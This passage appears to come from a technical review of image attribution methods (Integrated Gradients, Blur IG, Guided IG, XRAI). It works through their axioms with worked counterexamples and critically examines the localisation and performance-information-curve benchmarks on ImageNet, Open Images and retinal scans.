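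The second step of the uniqueness argument also needed repair, because Lerma and Lucas showed in 2021 that other single paths preserve symmetry. For instance, a path does so if each pixel's speed depends only on that pixel's starting and final values, since two pixels with the same endpoints then stay equal throughout. Affine scale invariance rules out these alternatives, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that IG is the only monotone path method that satisfies both this axiom and symmetry preservation. IG is therefore unique, but under more axioms than the 2017 paper listed.

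### What the blur path gives up

The blur path is not monotone. In the ring of nine pixels, the neighbour q of the bright pixel p starts at 1, rises to 2.25 and ends at 0. Suppose the model is F = q(p − 9). Between the starting values (p, q) = (1, 1) and the final values (9, 0), F rises when p brightens and when q darkens, so under non-decreasing positivity neither pixel can have a negative score. The straight line gives each pixel 4. The blur path, drawn with straight legs between the stages in the earlier table, gives p about 11.6 and q about −3.6. The score for q is negative because q brightens early, while p is still dim and brightening q lowers F the most.

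Blur IG therefore falls outside the family that the repaired theorem describes. This is an inference from the theorem, since Lundstrom and colleagues refute Xu and colleagues' proposition with a path of their own and don't examine the blur path. Blur IG's only remaining theoretical support is the scale-space argument, which concerns the images on the path, not how the method divides credit among pixels.

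Completeness also no longer implies sensitivity (a) when a path takes detours. On a monotone path, if only one feature differs between baseline and input, no other feature moves, so that feature must receive the whole change in output. The three-leg detour above gives a counterexample for non-monotone paths with F = x₁(1 − x₂). The output rises from 0 at (0, 0) to 1 at (1, 0), and only x₁ differs between the two points. But x₁ moves while x₂ = 1, when it has no effect, and x₂ receives all the attribution as it returns to 0. The 2026 survey by Sarpong and Commey states the implication without requiring a monotone path, and says that Blur IG satisfies sensitivity (a).

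This gap doesn't matter in practice for Blur IG. Sensitivity (a) concerns images that differ in exactly one pixel. A blur that only spreads light keeps the total brightness constant, so the photograph and its blurred copy can't differ in this way unless the software loses light at the image borders.

Blur IG also fails affine scale invariance, one of the four axioms in its own paper. For example, suppose two pixels with values (2, 0) blur to (1, 1), and the model's output is the second pixel's value. As the blur is removed, that pixel falls from 1 to 0 and receives an attribution of −1. If the first pixel's unit is halved, the values become (4, 0), the blurred image becomes (2, 2), and the second pixel receives −2, although neither its original value nor the model has changed. This problem rarely arises with photographs because all their pixels share a scale, and rescaling every pixel in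 the same way does not cause it.

### Two meanings of symmetry

Blur IG doesn't preserve symmetry between variables. It can give different attributions to two pixels that play identical roles in the model, even when both have the same starting value and the same final value. In the ring, q and r, the pixel four places from the bright one, both start at 1 and end at 0. For the model F = qr, IG gives each of them −½. On the blur path, r goes dark early while q is still brightening, so r receives about −1.55 and q about +0.55.

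Xu and colleagues think this axiom makes more sense for inputs without geometry, such as text. For images, they want the blur to be the same in all directions. Their kernel has equal weights to the left and right, and along rows and columns, so rotating a photograph by 90 degrees rotates every image on its blur path by the same amount.

That property of the path is called equivariance. The finished map turns with the photograph only if the network also responds to the turned picture as it did to the upright one, which ordinary classifiers needn't do. IG's path has a much broader equivariance, since shuffling the pixels in any order shuffles every image along the straight line in the same way. Blur IG's path lacks this broader equivariance because blurring mixes neighbouring pixels, and shuffling changes which pixels are neighbours.

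### Guided IG keeps symmetry but loses linearity

Kapishnikov and colleagues prove that Guided IG's path treats matching pixels equally, even though the path depends on the model. Two pixels match if swapping them never changes the model's output F and they have equal baseline values and equal input values.

1. Whenever the two variables have the same value, their partial derivatives are equal, because nudging one has the same effect as nudging the other.
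2. Guided IG ranks features by the size of these derivatives, so at such a point it selects both variables or neither.
3. If it selects both, they have the same distance to travel and move at the same speed.
4. They start out equal, so they stay equal along the whole path, and equal derivatives times equal speeds give equal attributions.

For F = xy, Guided IG moves both variables together from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and attributes ½ to each. But as with x²y, shifting the baseline to (0.01, 0) makes it move x first and attribute the whole change in F to y, while IG still splits it almost evenly.

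Sarpong and Commey reach the opposite conclusion about symmetry. They argue that a path shaped by gradients can't be equivariant when features change places. But relabelling the pixels and the model's inputs together also relabels the gradients, and therefore the path. They also describe Guided IG as following the steepest partial derivative, which reverses the published rule, but even a steepest-first rule would preserve symmetry by the proof above. Their axiom table marks implementation invariance as conditional for Guided IG. However, two networks that compute the same function have the same gradients at every image, so the method takes the same path for both.

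Linearity is the axiom that Guided IG breaks, and here their table credits it with a property it lacks. For a fixed path, linearity is automatic, because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. Guided IG may take a different path for each function:

| Model | Order of movement from (0, 0) to (1, 1) | Attribution (x, y) |
|---|---|---|
| F = x²y | y, then x, after an initial tie | (1, 0) |
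| G = 3y | x, then y | (0, 3) |
| F + G | x, then y | (0, 4) |
| Sum of the separate attributions | – | (1, 3) |

Adding 3y makes y's gradient larger than x's, so x now moves first and receives no attribution. The mismatch also occurs away from the tie at the origin. Starting from (0.01, 0.01), where the gradients differ, Guided IG gives about (0.01, 3.96) for the sum, while the separate attributions add up to about (1.00, 2.97). Kapishnikov and colleagues don't claim linearity, and they name additivity as a subject for further study. A user who averages the predictions of several networks therefore can't obtain the Guided IG map for that average by averaging the separate maps.

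The proof that Guided IG satisfies symmetry doesn't contradict IG's uniqueness. The repaired uniqueness theorem covers only methods that use the same mixture of paths for every model, and Guided IG's path depends on the model. Guided IG still satisfies sensitivity (a) and non-decreasing positivity because its path is always monotone.

Changing units can reverse Guided IG's order too. If y in x²y is measured in units ten times as large, its gradient grows tenfold, x moves first, and the attribution flips from (1, 0) to (0, 1). A slight change in the input can cause a similar flip. With the baseline (0, 0), the attribution is (3.96, 0) for the input (1.99, 1) and (0, 4.04) for the input (2.01, 1). IG can't jump like this on a function this smooth. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that if the model's gradient changes at a limited rate, so do IG's scores. They also show that IG's scores can jump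 when the function has kinks. For max(x₁, x₂), IG gives all the attribution to the larger variable, so the scores jump when the other variable becomes larger.

### What remains of completeness in XRAI

XRAI starts from pixel scores that are complete in an averaged sense. It averages the scores from a black and a white baseline, so they sum to the output for the photograph minus the mean of the outputs for the two baselines. The region scores do not keep this sum, because XRAI ranks regions by density, which is a region's total attribution divided by its area.

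Users can still recover the sum of the pixel scores if they keep the area of each region. In the earlier example with segments A, B and C, multiplying each density by its area and adding the results gives 0.6 + 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.7. This works because the algorithm counts each pixel only once, when it enters the mask. The mask must cover the whole image, and a map that shows only the order of the regions isn't enough to recover the sum.

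XRAI loses other guarantees because all pixels in a segment share one score. A pixel that the model ignores has an IG score of zero but receives its segment's attribution density, which violates sensitivity (b). Two interchangeable pixels can lie in different segments and receive different scores, which violates symmetry.

XRAI does not keep linearity because its segments can overlap. Suppose three pixels in a row belong to two segments, one with the first and second pixels and the other with the second and third. If one model gives the pixels scores of (3, 1, 0), XRAI takes the first segment and then the remaining pixel, and averaging the scores within each produces the map (2, 2, 0). Scores of (0, 1, 3) from another model produce (0, 2, 2). For the sum of the models, the scores are (3, 2, 3) and the segments tie. Taking the first one produces (2.5, 2.5, 3), but linearity requires the sum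 of the two maps, (2, 4, 2).

### What complete and linear methods can't tell apart

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proved that satisfying axioms can limit what an attribution reveals. If a model class is rich enough, as neural networks easily are, using the scores from any complete and linear method to infer how the model behaves can do no better than random guessing.

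Two one-feature models show why. Let f(t) = t and g(t) = 3t − 2t², with the baseline at 0 and the input at 1. Both functions equal 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness requires an attribution of 1 in each case. But near the input, increasing t raises f and lowers g. Someone who sees only the attribution can't tell whether a small increase in t would raise or lower the output.

Guided IG might appear to escape because it isn't linear. However, *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* uses a weaker condition under that name, which concerns only models that are sums of one-variable functions, f(x) = Σ fⱼ(xⱼ). For such a model, the gradient for feature j depends on xⱼ alone. Any path method, even one that adapts its path to the model, therefore gives the feature

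fⱼ(xⱼ) − fⱼ(x′ⱼ)

which is all the theorem needs. By this reasoning it covers IG, Blur IG and Guided IG alike.

The theorem also assumes that the baseline value lies outside the range of values in question. The two functions above can agree in total only because they can differ between 0 and the neighbourhood of 1. In Blur IG, a pixel in a smooth patch of sky may hardly differ from its blurred baseline, and the theorem then doesn't apply to small changes in that pixel. It also doesn't apply to a black pixel with a black baseline, but IG and Guided IG give that pixel a score of zero anyway.

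XRAI's final map is neither complete nor linear at the level of pixels, so the theorem doesn't cover it directly. XRAI still has the same limitation, because it builds the map from IG scores and from segments that don't depend on the model. Two models with identical IG scores for a photograph therefore have identical XRAI maps, even if the models differ in ways the scores don't capture.

This result means that the axioms alone can't justify reading a positive score as "brightening this pixel would raise the prediction". It is a worst case over many possible models, so maps of a particular trained network may still be informative. Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to define their question precisely and, where possible, answer it by running the model repeatedly on altered inputs.

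### The axioms compared

The XRAI entries refer to its final map, computed with black and white baselines. Continuity here means that if the model is smooth, a small change in the photograph can't make the scores change abruptly.

| Axiom | IG | Blur IG | Guided IG | XRAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Yes | Yes, relative to the most blurred image | Yes | Only after multiplying densities by areas |
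| Sensitivity (a) | Yes | Not implied by completeness, but the case can't arise if blurring conserves brightness | Yes | The case can't arise with two baselines |
| Sensitivity (b) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Linearity | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Implementation invariance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Symmetry between variables | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Non-decreasing positivity | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
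| Affine scale invariance | Yes | No | No | No, since segments depend on colour |
| Continuity | Yes | Yes | No | No |

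## How the three methods were scored on everyday photographs

Satisfying the axioms doesn't show whether a map picks out the pixels that a trained network relies on, so all three papers also report test scores on photographs. The scores come from localisation tests, which compare a saliency map with a box or outline people have drawn around the object, and from performance information curves, which use the network's predictions.

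### Comparing a map with a human annotation

A localisation test labels pixels inside the annotation as positive and pixels outside it as negative, then treats the attribution scores as predictions of those labels. The pixels that score above a threshold form a mask, which grows as the threshold falls. The ROC curve plots the fraction of object pixels included in the mask against the fraction of background pixels included, across all thresholds. AUC is the area under this curve, and it equals the probability that a random pixel inside the annotation scores higher than a random pixel outside it, with a tie counting as half. AUC is about 0.5 for a random map and 1 for a perfect one.

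The other two measures, F1 and mean absolute error (MAE), judge a single mask. Precision is the share of the mask that lies on the object, and recall is the share of the object that the mask covers. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

MAE is the average difference between the mask and the annotation, so for a mask of zeros and ones it is the share of wrong pixels. *IDGI* (Yang, Wang and Bilgic, 2023) ran the same tests for a later refinement of IG, choosing the best threshold separately for each photograph.

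Suppose an image has two object pixels with scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three background pixels with scores of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair an object pixel with a background pixel, and the object pixel scores higher in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. The mask with the highest F1 contains the three highest-scoring pixels. Its precision is 2/3 and its recall is 1, so its F1 is 0.8. One pixel in five is wrong, so the MAE is 0.2.

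A map can get a high F1 even when it contains no information. A mask that covers the whole image has a recall of 1 and a precision of p, the annotated object's share of the image, so its F1 is 2p/(1 + p). If the object fills half the image, F1 is 0.67. The F1 at the best threshold is never lower than this baseline, because a low enough threshold includes every pixel. AUC doesn't have this problem, so it is the most useful of the three measures for comparing methods.

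### How performance information curves work

Kapishnikov and colleagues introduced performance information curves in the XRAI paper. The test has six steps:

1. Blur the photograph heavily.
2. Restore the original values of the top-ranked k per cent of pixels. The result is a "bokeh" image, named after the photographic effect of a sharp subject on a blurred background.
3. Compress this image in the lossless WebP format and divide its file size by that of the compressed original. The ratio is the image's information level.
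4. Run the classifier on the bokeh image.
5. Repeat for other values of k and for every photograph in the test set, and sort all the bokeh images into bins by information level.
6. Plot the classifier's performance in each bin and compute the area under the curve.

The accuracy information curve (AIC) plots the share of images in each bin that the network classifies correctly. The softmax information curve (SIC) plots the median ratio in each bin, where the ratio is the network's probability for the original class on the bokeh image divided by its probability for that class on the untouched photograph. If the probability is 0.6 on the bokeh image and 0.8 on the photograph, the ratio is 0.75. A larger area under either curve is better. Yang and colleagues' version used a blur radius of 20 pixels, 25 values of k and 100 bins.

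Kapishnikov and colleagues start from a blurred image because blacking out the unimportant pixels leaves sharp borders that can affect the prediction. They also want to test the whole ranking. In a photograph of a husky in snow, the dog alone may be enough for a correct classification, but an engineer would also want to know whether the snow ranked second in importance.

The horizontal axis is file size, which approximates how much information the restored pixels add. Kapishnikov and colleagues rejected the number of restored pixels as a measure because a few pixels along edges can convey more than the same number in a smooth area. For example, a sketch of a cat is easier to recognise than a small patch of its fur. Counting pixels would therefore put maps with connected regions at a disadvantage against maps that scatter their high scores widely.

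Compression exploits predictable patterns, and scattered pixels are hard to predict. Suppose a row of 16 pixels has 4 sharp ones, none at the ends, and the rest are blurred. If the sharp pixels are all next to each other, the row has two borders between sharp and blurred. If they are all separated, it has eight. Abrupt changes generally take more data to store, so a grainy map reaches a given file size with fewer restored pixels, which leaves the network less of the object to work with. XRAI's connected regions have fewer borders, so they generally allow more pixels to be restored at the same file size.

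The test's calculation needs no human annotations, but a human preference went into its design. The XRAI paper justifies using file size partly because people find cluttered maps harder to understand. Google's PAIR team nevertheless calls the test a "human independent metric", and in the Guided IG paper Kapishnikov and colleagues argue that it evaluates a method from the model's perspective. They reason that a method should restore the original probability sooner if it correctly identifies the parts of the image the model relies on.

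*DEX-AR* (2026) adapts this approach to models that answer questions about images. It keeps WebP file size but replaces the class probability with perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the correct answer.

### XRAI's results

The XRAI paper reports the areas under both curves for two networks on ImageNet photographs. "Gradient × input" is the raw gradient multiplied by the pixel's value. Bold marks the highest score in each column.

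| Method | ResNet-50, SIC | ResNet-50, AIC | Inception, SIC | Inception, AIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.749 | **0.728** | **0.720** | **0.727** |
| Grad-CAM | **0.760** | 0.727 | 0.703 | 0.724 |
| IG, four random baselines | 0.623 | 0.636 | 0.595 | 0.638 |
| IG, black and white baselines | 0.575 | 0.579 | 0.601 | 0.634 |
| IG, black baseline | 0.515 | 0.527 | 0.530 | 0.576 |
| Gradient | 0.521 | 0.532 | 0.480 | 0.543 |
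| Edge detector | 0.473 | 0.552 | 0.403 | 0.514 |
| Random order | 0.445 | 0.473 | 0.278 | 0.401 |
| Gradient × input | 0.315 | 0.392 | 0.298 | 0.409 |

XRAI leads in three columns, but Grad-CAM has the higher SIC on ResNet-50. According to a figure caption in the paper, XRAI "outperforms all other methods", which is true of the two sets of curves in that figure (SIC on Inception and AIC on ResNet-50). The abstract makes the same claim in general terms, but the SIC result on ResNet-50 contradicts it. Two of XRAI's three leads over Grad-CAM are only 0.001 and 0.003, and the paper gives no margins of error, so the two methods are about equal on these curves.

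XRAI's lead over plain IG is much larger, but only part of it comes from the regions. On ResNet-50, adding a white baseline raises IG's SIC from 0.515 to 0.575, about a quarter of the total improvement, and grouping the pixels into regions raises it to 0.749. Some of the rest may arise because SIC measures information by file size, which favors connected regions.

At the bottom of the table, with ResNet-50, an edge detector that doesn't use the network has a higher AIC than IG with a black baseline, and gradient × input does worse than a random order. Either these two attribution methods are very poor at finding what the network uses, or something else lowers their scores, such as the graininess of their maps.

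Kapishnikov and colleagues defend the curves by pointing out that random orders score poorly, so the choice of pixels matters. They also argue that the rankings match what people see in the maps. In a photograph of two Norfolk terriers, for example, restoring the 20 per cent of the image that XRAI ranks highest reveals both dogs and recovers the correct label, while the edge detector picks many unrelated areas. They note that localisation tests rank the methods similarly, and suggest using the curves instead where no annotations exist.

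The comparison with random orders is the strongest of these arguments. Agreement with people's visual judgements and annotations is weak support for a test meant to measure what affects the model's output. That agreement is also only approximate, since IG with four random baselines has a clearly higher SIC on ResNet-50 than IG with black and white baselines, but a lower localisation AUC.

### Blur IG and the same localisation scores

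XRAI's lead is clearer in localisation. The table below combines the ImageNet results from the XRAI and Blur IG papers. Lower MAE is better.

| Method | AUC | F1 | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | **0.836** | **0.786** | **0.149** |
| Grad-CAM | 0.742 | 0.715 | 0.194 |
| Blur IG | 0.738 | 0.693 | 0.209 |
| IG, black and white baselines | 0.729 | 0.681 | 0.216 |
| IG, black baseline | 0.710 | 0.674 | 0.219 |
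| IG, four random baselines | 0.709 | 0.674 | 0.223 |

Blur IG has an AUC of 0.738, which is close to Grad-CAM's. It scores 0.028 higher than IG with a black baseline, but only 0.009 higher than IG with black and white baselines.

Xu and colleagues tested the methods on 9,684 ImageNet photographs with the Inception-v1 network. All 15 of their figures for the five older methods match those in the XRAI paper to three decimal places, so they may have copied the figures or rerun the same evaluation. The XRAI paper calls the test data the "ImageNet segmentation dataset", which suggests outlines, while Xu and colleagues describe the annotations as bounding boxes. Either one of the descriptions is wrong or the annotations were different, in which case Blur IG's score isn't comparable with the others.

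The difference matters because a box also contains background. A round object that touches all four sides of a square box fills only 79 per cent of it, so a map that marked the object perfectly would still miss 21 per cent of the positive pixels. *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020) sets out a testing protocol for methods that find objects without having been trained on outlines. It warns that boxes don't allow exact measurement of pixel-level precision and recall, the two quantities used to calculate F1.

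### Guided IG on ImageNet and Open Images

The Guided IG paper covers more networks and a second collection of photographs, Open Images. Kapishnikov and colleagues used only annotated photographs whose true class was among the network's top five predictions. That left about 4,000 ImageNet photographs for each network, and they took 5,000 from Open Images. The localisation AUCs below use a black baseline for methods that need one.

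| Method | ImageNet, MobileNet | ImageNet, Inception | ImageNet, ResNet | Open Images, ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge detector | 0.611 | 0.610 | 0.611 | 0.606 |
| Gradient | 0.614 | 0.634 | 0.650 | 0.505 |
| IG | 0.629 | 0.655 | 0.669 | 0.557 |
| Blur IG | 0.652 | 0.662 | 0.663 | 0.619 |
| Guided IG, no anchors | 0.705 | 0.712 | 0.711 | 0.630 |
| Guided IG, 20 anchors | 0.691 | 0.696 | 0.706 | 0.624 |
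| Grad-CAM | 0.776 | 0.761 | 0.755 | 0.474 |
| SmoothGrad with IG | 0.742 | 0.773 | 0.781 | 0.662 |
| SmoothGrad with Guided IG, 20 anchors | 0.767 | 0.795 | 0.799 | 0.685 |
| XRAI with IG | 0.731 | 0.765 | 0.762 | 0.631 |
| XRAI with Guided IG, no anchors | **0.838** | **0.829** | **0.821** | 0.718 |
| XRAI with Guided IG, 20 anchors | 0.808 | 0.819 | 0.809 | **0.719** |

Guided IG beats IG and Blur IG in every column. The Guided IG paper's abstract says that the method outperforms related methods in nearly every experiment, which is fair if "related" means other single-path methods. On ImageNet, both Grad-CAM and plain IG with SmoothGrad score higher than Guided IG on all three networks. But at the Saliency Library's default of 25 noisy copies, SmoothGrad takes 25 times as much computation as a single IG map.

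Blur IG's advantage over IG is smaller here than in its own paper. Blur IG leads by 0.007 on Inception and trails by 0.006 on ResNet. The two papers used different versions of Inception and different numbers of photographs, so their absolute scores aren't comparable, but the small gap suggests that Blur IG's benefit depends on the network.

On Open Images, Grad-CAM drops to 0.474, which is below chance. The paper doesn't explain the drop. One possible reason, from the XRAI paper, is that Grad-CAM tended to highlight the area between the animals in photographs with two birds or two snails. Photographs in Open Images often have labels for several objects. Their masks also leave out many objects, according to *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*. If a picture shows three cats and only one has a mask, a map that correctly marks all three will lose points for the other two.

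The SIC scores, with black and white baselines, give a different picture:

| Method | ImageNet, MobileNet | ImageNet, Inception | ImageNet, ResNet | Open Images, ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI with Guided IG, 40 anchors | **0.692** | **0.752** | **0.771** | **0.866** |
| Grad-CAM | 0.691 | 0.739 | 0.763 | 0.662 |
| XRAI with IG | 0.671 | 0.736 | 0.755 | 0.843 |
| Guided IG, 40 anchors | 0.453 | 0.551 | 0.592 | 0.734 |
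| Guided IG, 20 anchors | 0.453 | 0.546 | 0.584 | 0.701 |
| Guided IG, no anchors | 0.423 | 0.516 | 0.550 | 0.634 |
| Blur IG | 0.411 | 0.501 | 0.560 | 0.659 |
| IG | 0.402 | 0.499 | 0.544 | 0.694 |
| Gradient | 0.368 | 0.431 | 0.510 | 0.595 |
| Edge detector | 0.300 | 0.371 | 0.405 | 0.537 |

On Open Images, Guided IG without anchors scores 0.634, below IG at 0.694 and Blur IG at 0.659. In localisation, with the same network and baselines, it scores 0.625 to IG's 0.572, so the adaptive path improves on IG in one test but not the other.

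The effect of anchors also depends on the metric. On ImageNet with Inception and black and white baselines, increasing the number of anchors from 0 to 40 lowers the localisation AUC from 0.738 to 0.706 but raises SIC from 0.516 to 0.551. Fewer anchors seem to concentrate the scores on the object without making the top-ranked pixels more useful to the network.

The gap between pixel and region methods is far larger than any gap between integration paths. On ImageNet, XRAI with plain IG scores at least 0.16 higher than the best version of Guided IG alone. Grad-CAM scores slightly higher than XRAI with plain IG on all three ImageNet networks. On Open Images, however, XRAI scores 0.843 and Grad-CAM scores 0.662.

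### The effect of the baseline

The score of 0.829 for XRAI combined with Guided IG looks like a large gain over the 0.765 for XRAI with IG. But both use a black baseline, and the original XRAI uses black and white. Kapishnikov and colleagues also report localisation AUCs for other baselines:

| Method | ImageNet, black | ImageNet, black and white | ImageNet, two random | Open Images, black | Open Images, black and white | Open Images, two random |
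|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.655 | 0.667 | 0.689 | 0.557 | 0.572 | 0.600 |
| Guided IG, no anchors | 0.712 | 0.738 | 0.722 | 0.630 | 0.625 | 0.607 |
| Guided IG, 20 anchors | 0.696 | 0.714 | 0.704 | 0.624 | 0.639 | 0.617 |
| XRAI with IG | 0.765 | 0.820 | 0.843 | 0.631 | 0.697 | 0.747 |
| XRAI with Guided IG, no anchors | 0.829 | 0.854 | 0.843 | 0.718 | 0.714 | 0.674 |
| XRAI with Guided IG, 20 anchors | 0.819 | 0.852 | 0.851 | 0.719 | 0.764 | 0.744 |

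On ImageNet, where the scores are for Inception, switching XRAI from IG to Guided IG without anchors raises XRAI's score by 0.064 with a black baseline, by 0.034 with black and white baselines, and not at all with two random images. On Open Images, the same switch raises the score by 0.087 with a black baseline but lowers it by 0.073 with two random images. So a better baseline gives XRAI much of the improvement that Guided IG would otherwise bring.

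Used alone, Guided IG beats IG with every baseline in the table, but its lead is smaller with random baselines. On Open Images, the lead falls from 0.073 with a black baseline to 0.007 with two random images. The scores support Kapishnikov and colleagues' conclusion that Guided IG performs well whatever the baseline, but its advantage over IG depends on which baseline is used.

### What an outline leaves out

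An edge detector is a useful control because its map contains no information about the network. The one in the Guided IG paper gives each pixel the average absolute difference between its brightness and that of its eight neighbours. On ImageNet with Inception, it scores 0.610 in localisation, against 0.655 for IG. A random map scores 0.5, so the edge detector's improvement over chance is 71 per cent of IG's. With MobileNet, the share is 86 per cent. On Open Images, the edge detector scores higher than the gradient, IG and Grad-CAM.

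Kapishnikov and colleagues explain in the XRAI paper that edge detection works well when one object fills most of the picture, because most edges then belong to it. A high localisation score can therefore reflect how people compose photographs. A map with the same bright central spot for every image would be another useful control, and *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* includes one. None of the three Google papers does, so it isn't clear how much of any method's score comes from objects being near the centre.

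Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024), in *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, raise a more fundamental objection to scoring maps against object outlines. An attribution map should show the regions a network actually uses, which may differ from the outlined region it should use. If the network relies on the background, a good map should reveal this flaw, but it will score lower on the localisation test for doing so. They add that the network may be able to classify an object from only part of it.

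The leopard from the XRAI paper shows how much this can lower a score. The classifier needed only the leopard's face. Suppose the face makes up 20 per cent of the leopard, and a map gives the face a high score and every other pixel zero. Each face pixel outranks every background pixel, while the other 80 per cent of the leopard ties with the background. The AUC is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, slightly below the edge detector's average. A map that highlighted the whole leopard and no background would score 1, even though the classifier didn't need most of those pixels.

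XRAI's segments often follow the object's outline, which suits this test. Its score of 0.836 is therefore good evidence that XRAI finds objects, but much weaker evidence that the network used the whole of each object.

### How reliable the restoration tests are

Performance information curves avoid this objection by using the network's own predictions, but related tests can rank methods inconsistently. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, examined tests that remove pixels in order of attribution. They used one network, 10,000 small photographs, four attribution methods and an edge detector, and checked whether each test ranked the methods in the same order from one photograph to the next. They measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for random ones. The highest value they found was 0.48, and researchers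 often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable.

The order of removal also mattered. Gradient × input was among the best methods when Tomsett and colleagues removed the most important pixels first, but it came last when they removed the least important first, and the edge detector was then among the best. Edge detectors give low scores to large areas of even colour, and removing those areas has little effect on the network's output. Tomsett and colleagues caution that their results show such tests can be unreliable, not that they always are. Averages over thousands of photographs were quite precise, so a higher average SIC can be real but still be a poor guide to which method gives the better map of a particular photograph.

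*Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) measured the same kind of consistency for many tests and several datasets. No group of tests was best overall, and the most suitable choice depended on the dataset and the network.

Another difficulty is that the shape of the altered area can itself reveal the class. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, express this with mutual information, written I, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Let C be the class, M the mask of removed pixels and x′ the altered image. Then

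I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side determines how accurately a classifier can label the altered images. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixel values, which the test is supposed to measure. The second term is the information in the shape of the mask. The third term can cancel the second, but it falls to zero if the mask is plainly visible in the altered image, as when the removed pixels all have one special colour.

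Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right. A good attribution method will remove the object, but a retrained classifier can still get the answer from the position of the hole, so accuracy stays high and the good method gets a bad score. To reduce this leak, Rong and colleagues fill the gaps with noisy estimates that hide the mask. Their test, ROAD, also needs no retraining, which cuts computation by up to 99 per cent.

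Performance information curves may leak information in a similar way, which would favour XRAI. A restored region is sharp against a blurred background, so its border is visible. If the region is shaped like a bird, the network might recognise the outline as well as the pixels inside it. Rong and colleagues' result doesn't show how large this effect would be, because they analysed classifiers retrained on altered images, whereas the curves use the original network. Recent papers tend to combine several tests. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, for instance, adds ROAD and three localisation measures to its insertion and deletion scores.

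The curves also depend on how many photographs fall into each bin. Yang and colleagues found that few bokeh images had small file sizes, which made the left end of the curve erratic. They proposed measuring structural similarity to the original image instead of file size.

Nieradzik and colleagues checked the tests themselves using two control maps that should rank last, one made of random values and the other produced by an edge detector. They ranked these against 14 attribution methods in 15 combinations of network and dataset. The table shows how often each control ranked where it should.

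| Test | Edge detector second to last | Random map last |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 3 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| Insertion into a black image | 4 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| Insertion into a blurred image | 12 of 15 | 12 of 15 |

Insertion into a blurred image is the closest to a performance information curve, and it does much better than the other two tests. This supports Kapishnikov and colleagues' decision to start from a blur. Even so, restoring more pixels lowered the network's confidence in 35 per cent of steps, which suggests that the network reacts to the partly blurred images in ways unrelated to the importance of the pixels. The choice of test can also change which method ranks first. On one photograph, Guided IG came first of four methods in the deletion test, but Blur IG came first in the insertion test.

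Nieradzik and colleagues propose a test that changes every pixel value by only one brightness level out of 255, in the direction that most harms the prediction, and then undoes the changes in order of attribution. Both controls ranked where they should in all 15 cases. But this test is also biased. For such small changes, each pixel's effect is roughly proportional to the size of its gradient, so ranking pixels by the raw gradient is close to the best possible strategy. SmoothGrad came first and the raw gradient second. The test therefore measures sensitivity near the photograph, whereas IG and its descendants explain the whole change from the baseline.

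Localisation AUC and performance information curves both ignore the size of the attributions. Scores of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01 for three pixels give the same result as 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, because the pixels are in the same order. Completeness, the defining property of path methods, concerns those sizes, so neither test checks whether it makes their maps more informative. *FRInGe* (2026) includes a measure that uses the sizes. As it restores pixels, it compares the share of the total attribution restored so far with the network's recovery in confidence.

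## Retinal scans: where the ranking changes

On everyday photographs, XRAI located objects better than IG, Blur IG or Grad-CAM. When Xu and colleagues ran the same comparison on fundus photographs, which show the back of the eye, XRAI had the lowest AUC. The network grades these photographs for diabetic retinopathy, which is retinal damage caused by diabetes. In *Systematic Comparison of Heatmapping Techniques in Deep Learning*, Van Craenendonck, Elen and colleagues (2020) describe the disease as the leading cause of blindness among working-age adults.

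Specialists grade diabetic retinopathy by its lesions. Microaneurysms and haemorrhages (spots of bleeding) are typically small, round and dark red, according to *A Study on the Interpretability of Diabetic Retinopathy Diagnostic Models*. Hard exudates are white or yellowish deposits, and soft exudates are irregular patches that blend into the tissue around them. New blood vessels grow at the most severe stage. The lesions can be scattered across the retina, so there is no single object to outline.

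The lesions also differ greatly in size. In IDRiD, a public set of 81 scans in which specialists marked every lesion, microaneurysms account for only 1 per cent of the lesion pixels. An ordinary AUC counts every lesion pixel equally, so a map that missed every microaneurysm in such a set would lose at most 0.01 in AUC. Yet microaneurysms are crucial for early diagnosis, so Van Craenendonck and colleagues give each of their pixels about 47 times the weight of a haemorrhage pixel. The Google papers report no such weighting.

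### Blur IG on 141 scans

Xu and colleagues used an Inception-v4 network and compared each map with outlines of the lesions:

| Method | AUC | F1 | MAE (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur IG | **0.831** | 0.293 | 0.061 |
| IG, black baseline | 0.828 | 0.307 | 0.062 |
| IG, four random baselines | 0.827 | **0.344** | 0.060 |
| IG, black and white baselines | 0.818 | 0.296 | 0.062 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.817 | 0.249 | **0.058** |
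| XRAI | 0.805 | 0.285 | 0.068 |

Blur IG leads on AUC, but only by 0.003, and the paper gives no margin of error. IG with random baselines has a clearly better F1. Grad-CAM has the worst F1 but the lowest MAE, which is possible because a mask that marks almost nothing makes few errors when the lesions are small. Blur IG beats XRAI on all three measures, but the table doesn't show that it has an advantage over plain IG.

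Even with an AUC above 0.8, most of the highest-scoring pixels can lie outside the lesions, which fits the low F1 scores. Suppose lesions cover 1 per cent of a scan with a million pixels, or 10,000 pixels. With an AUC of 0.83, an average of 17 per cent of the background, about 168,000 pixels, scores higher than each lesion pixel.

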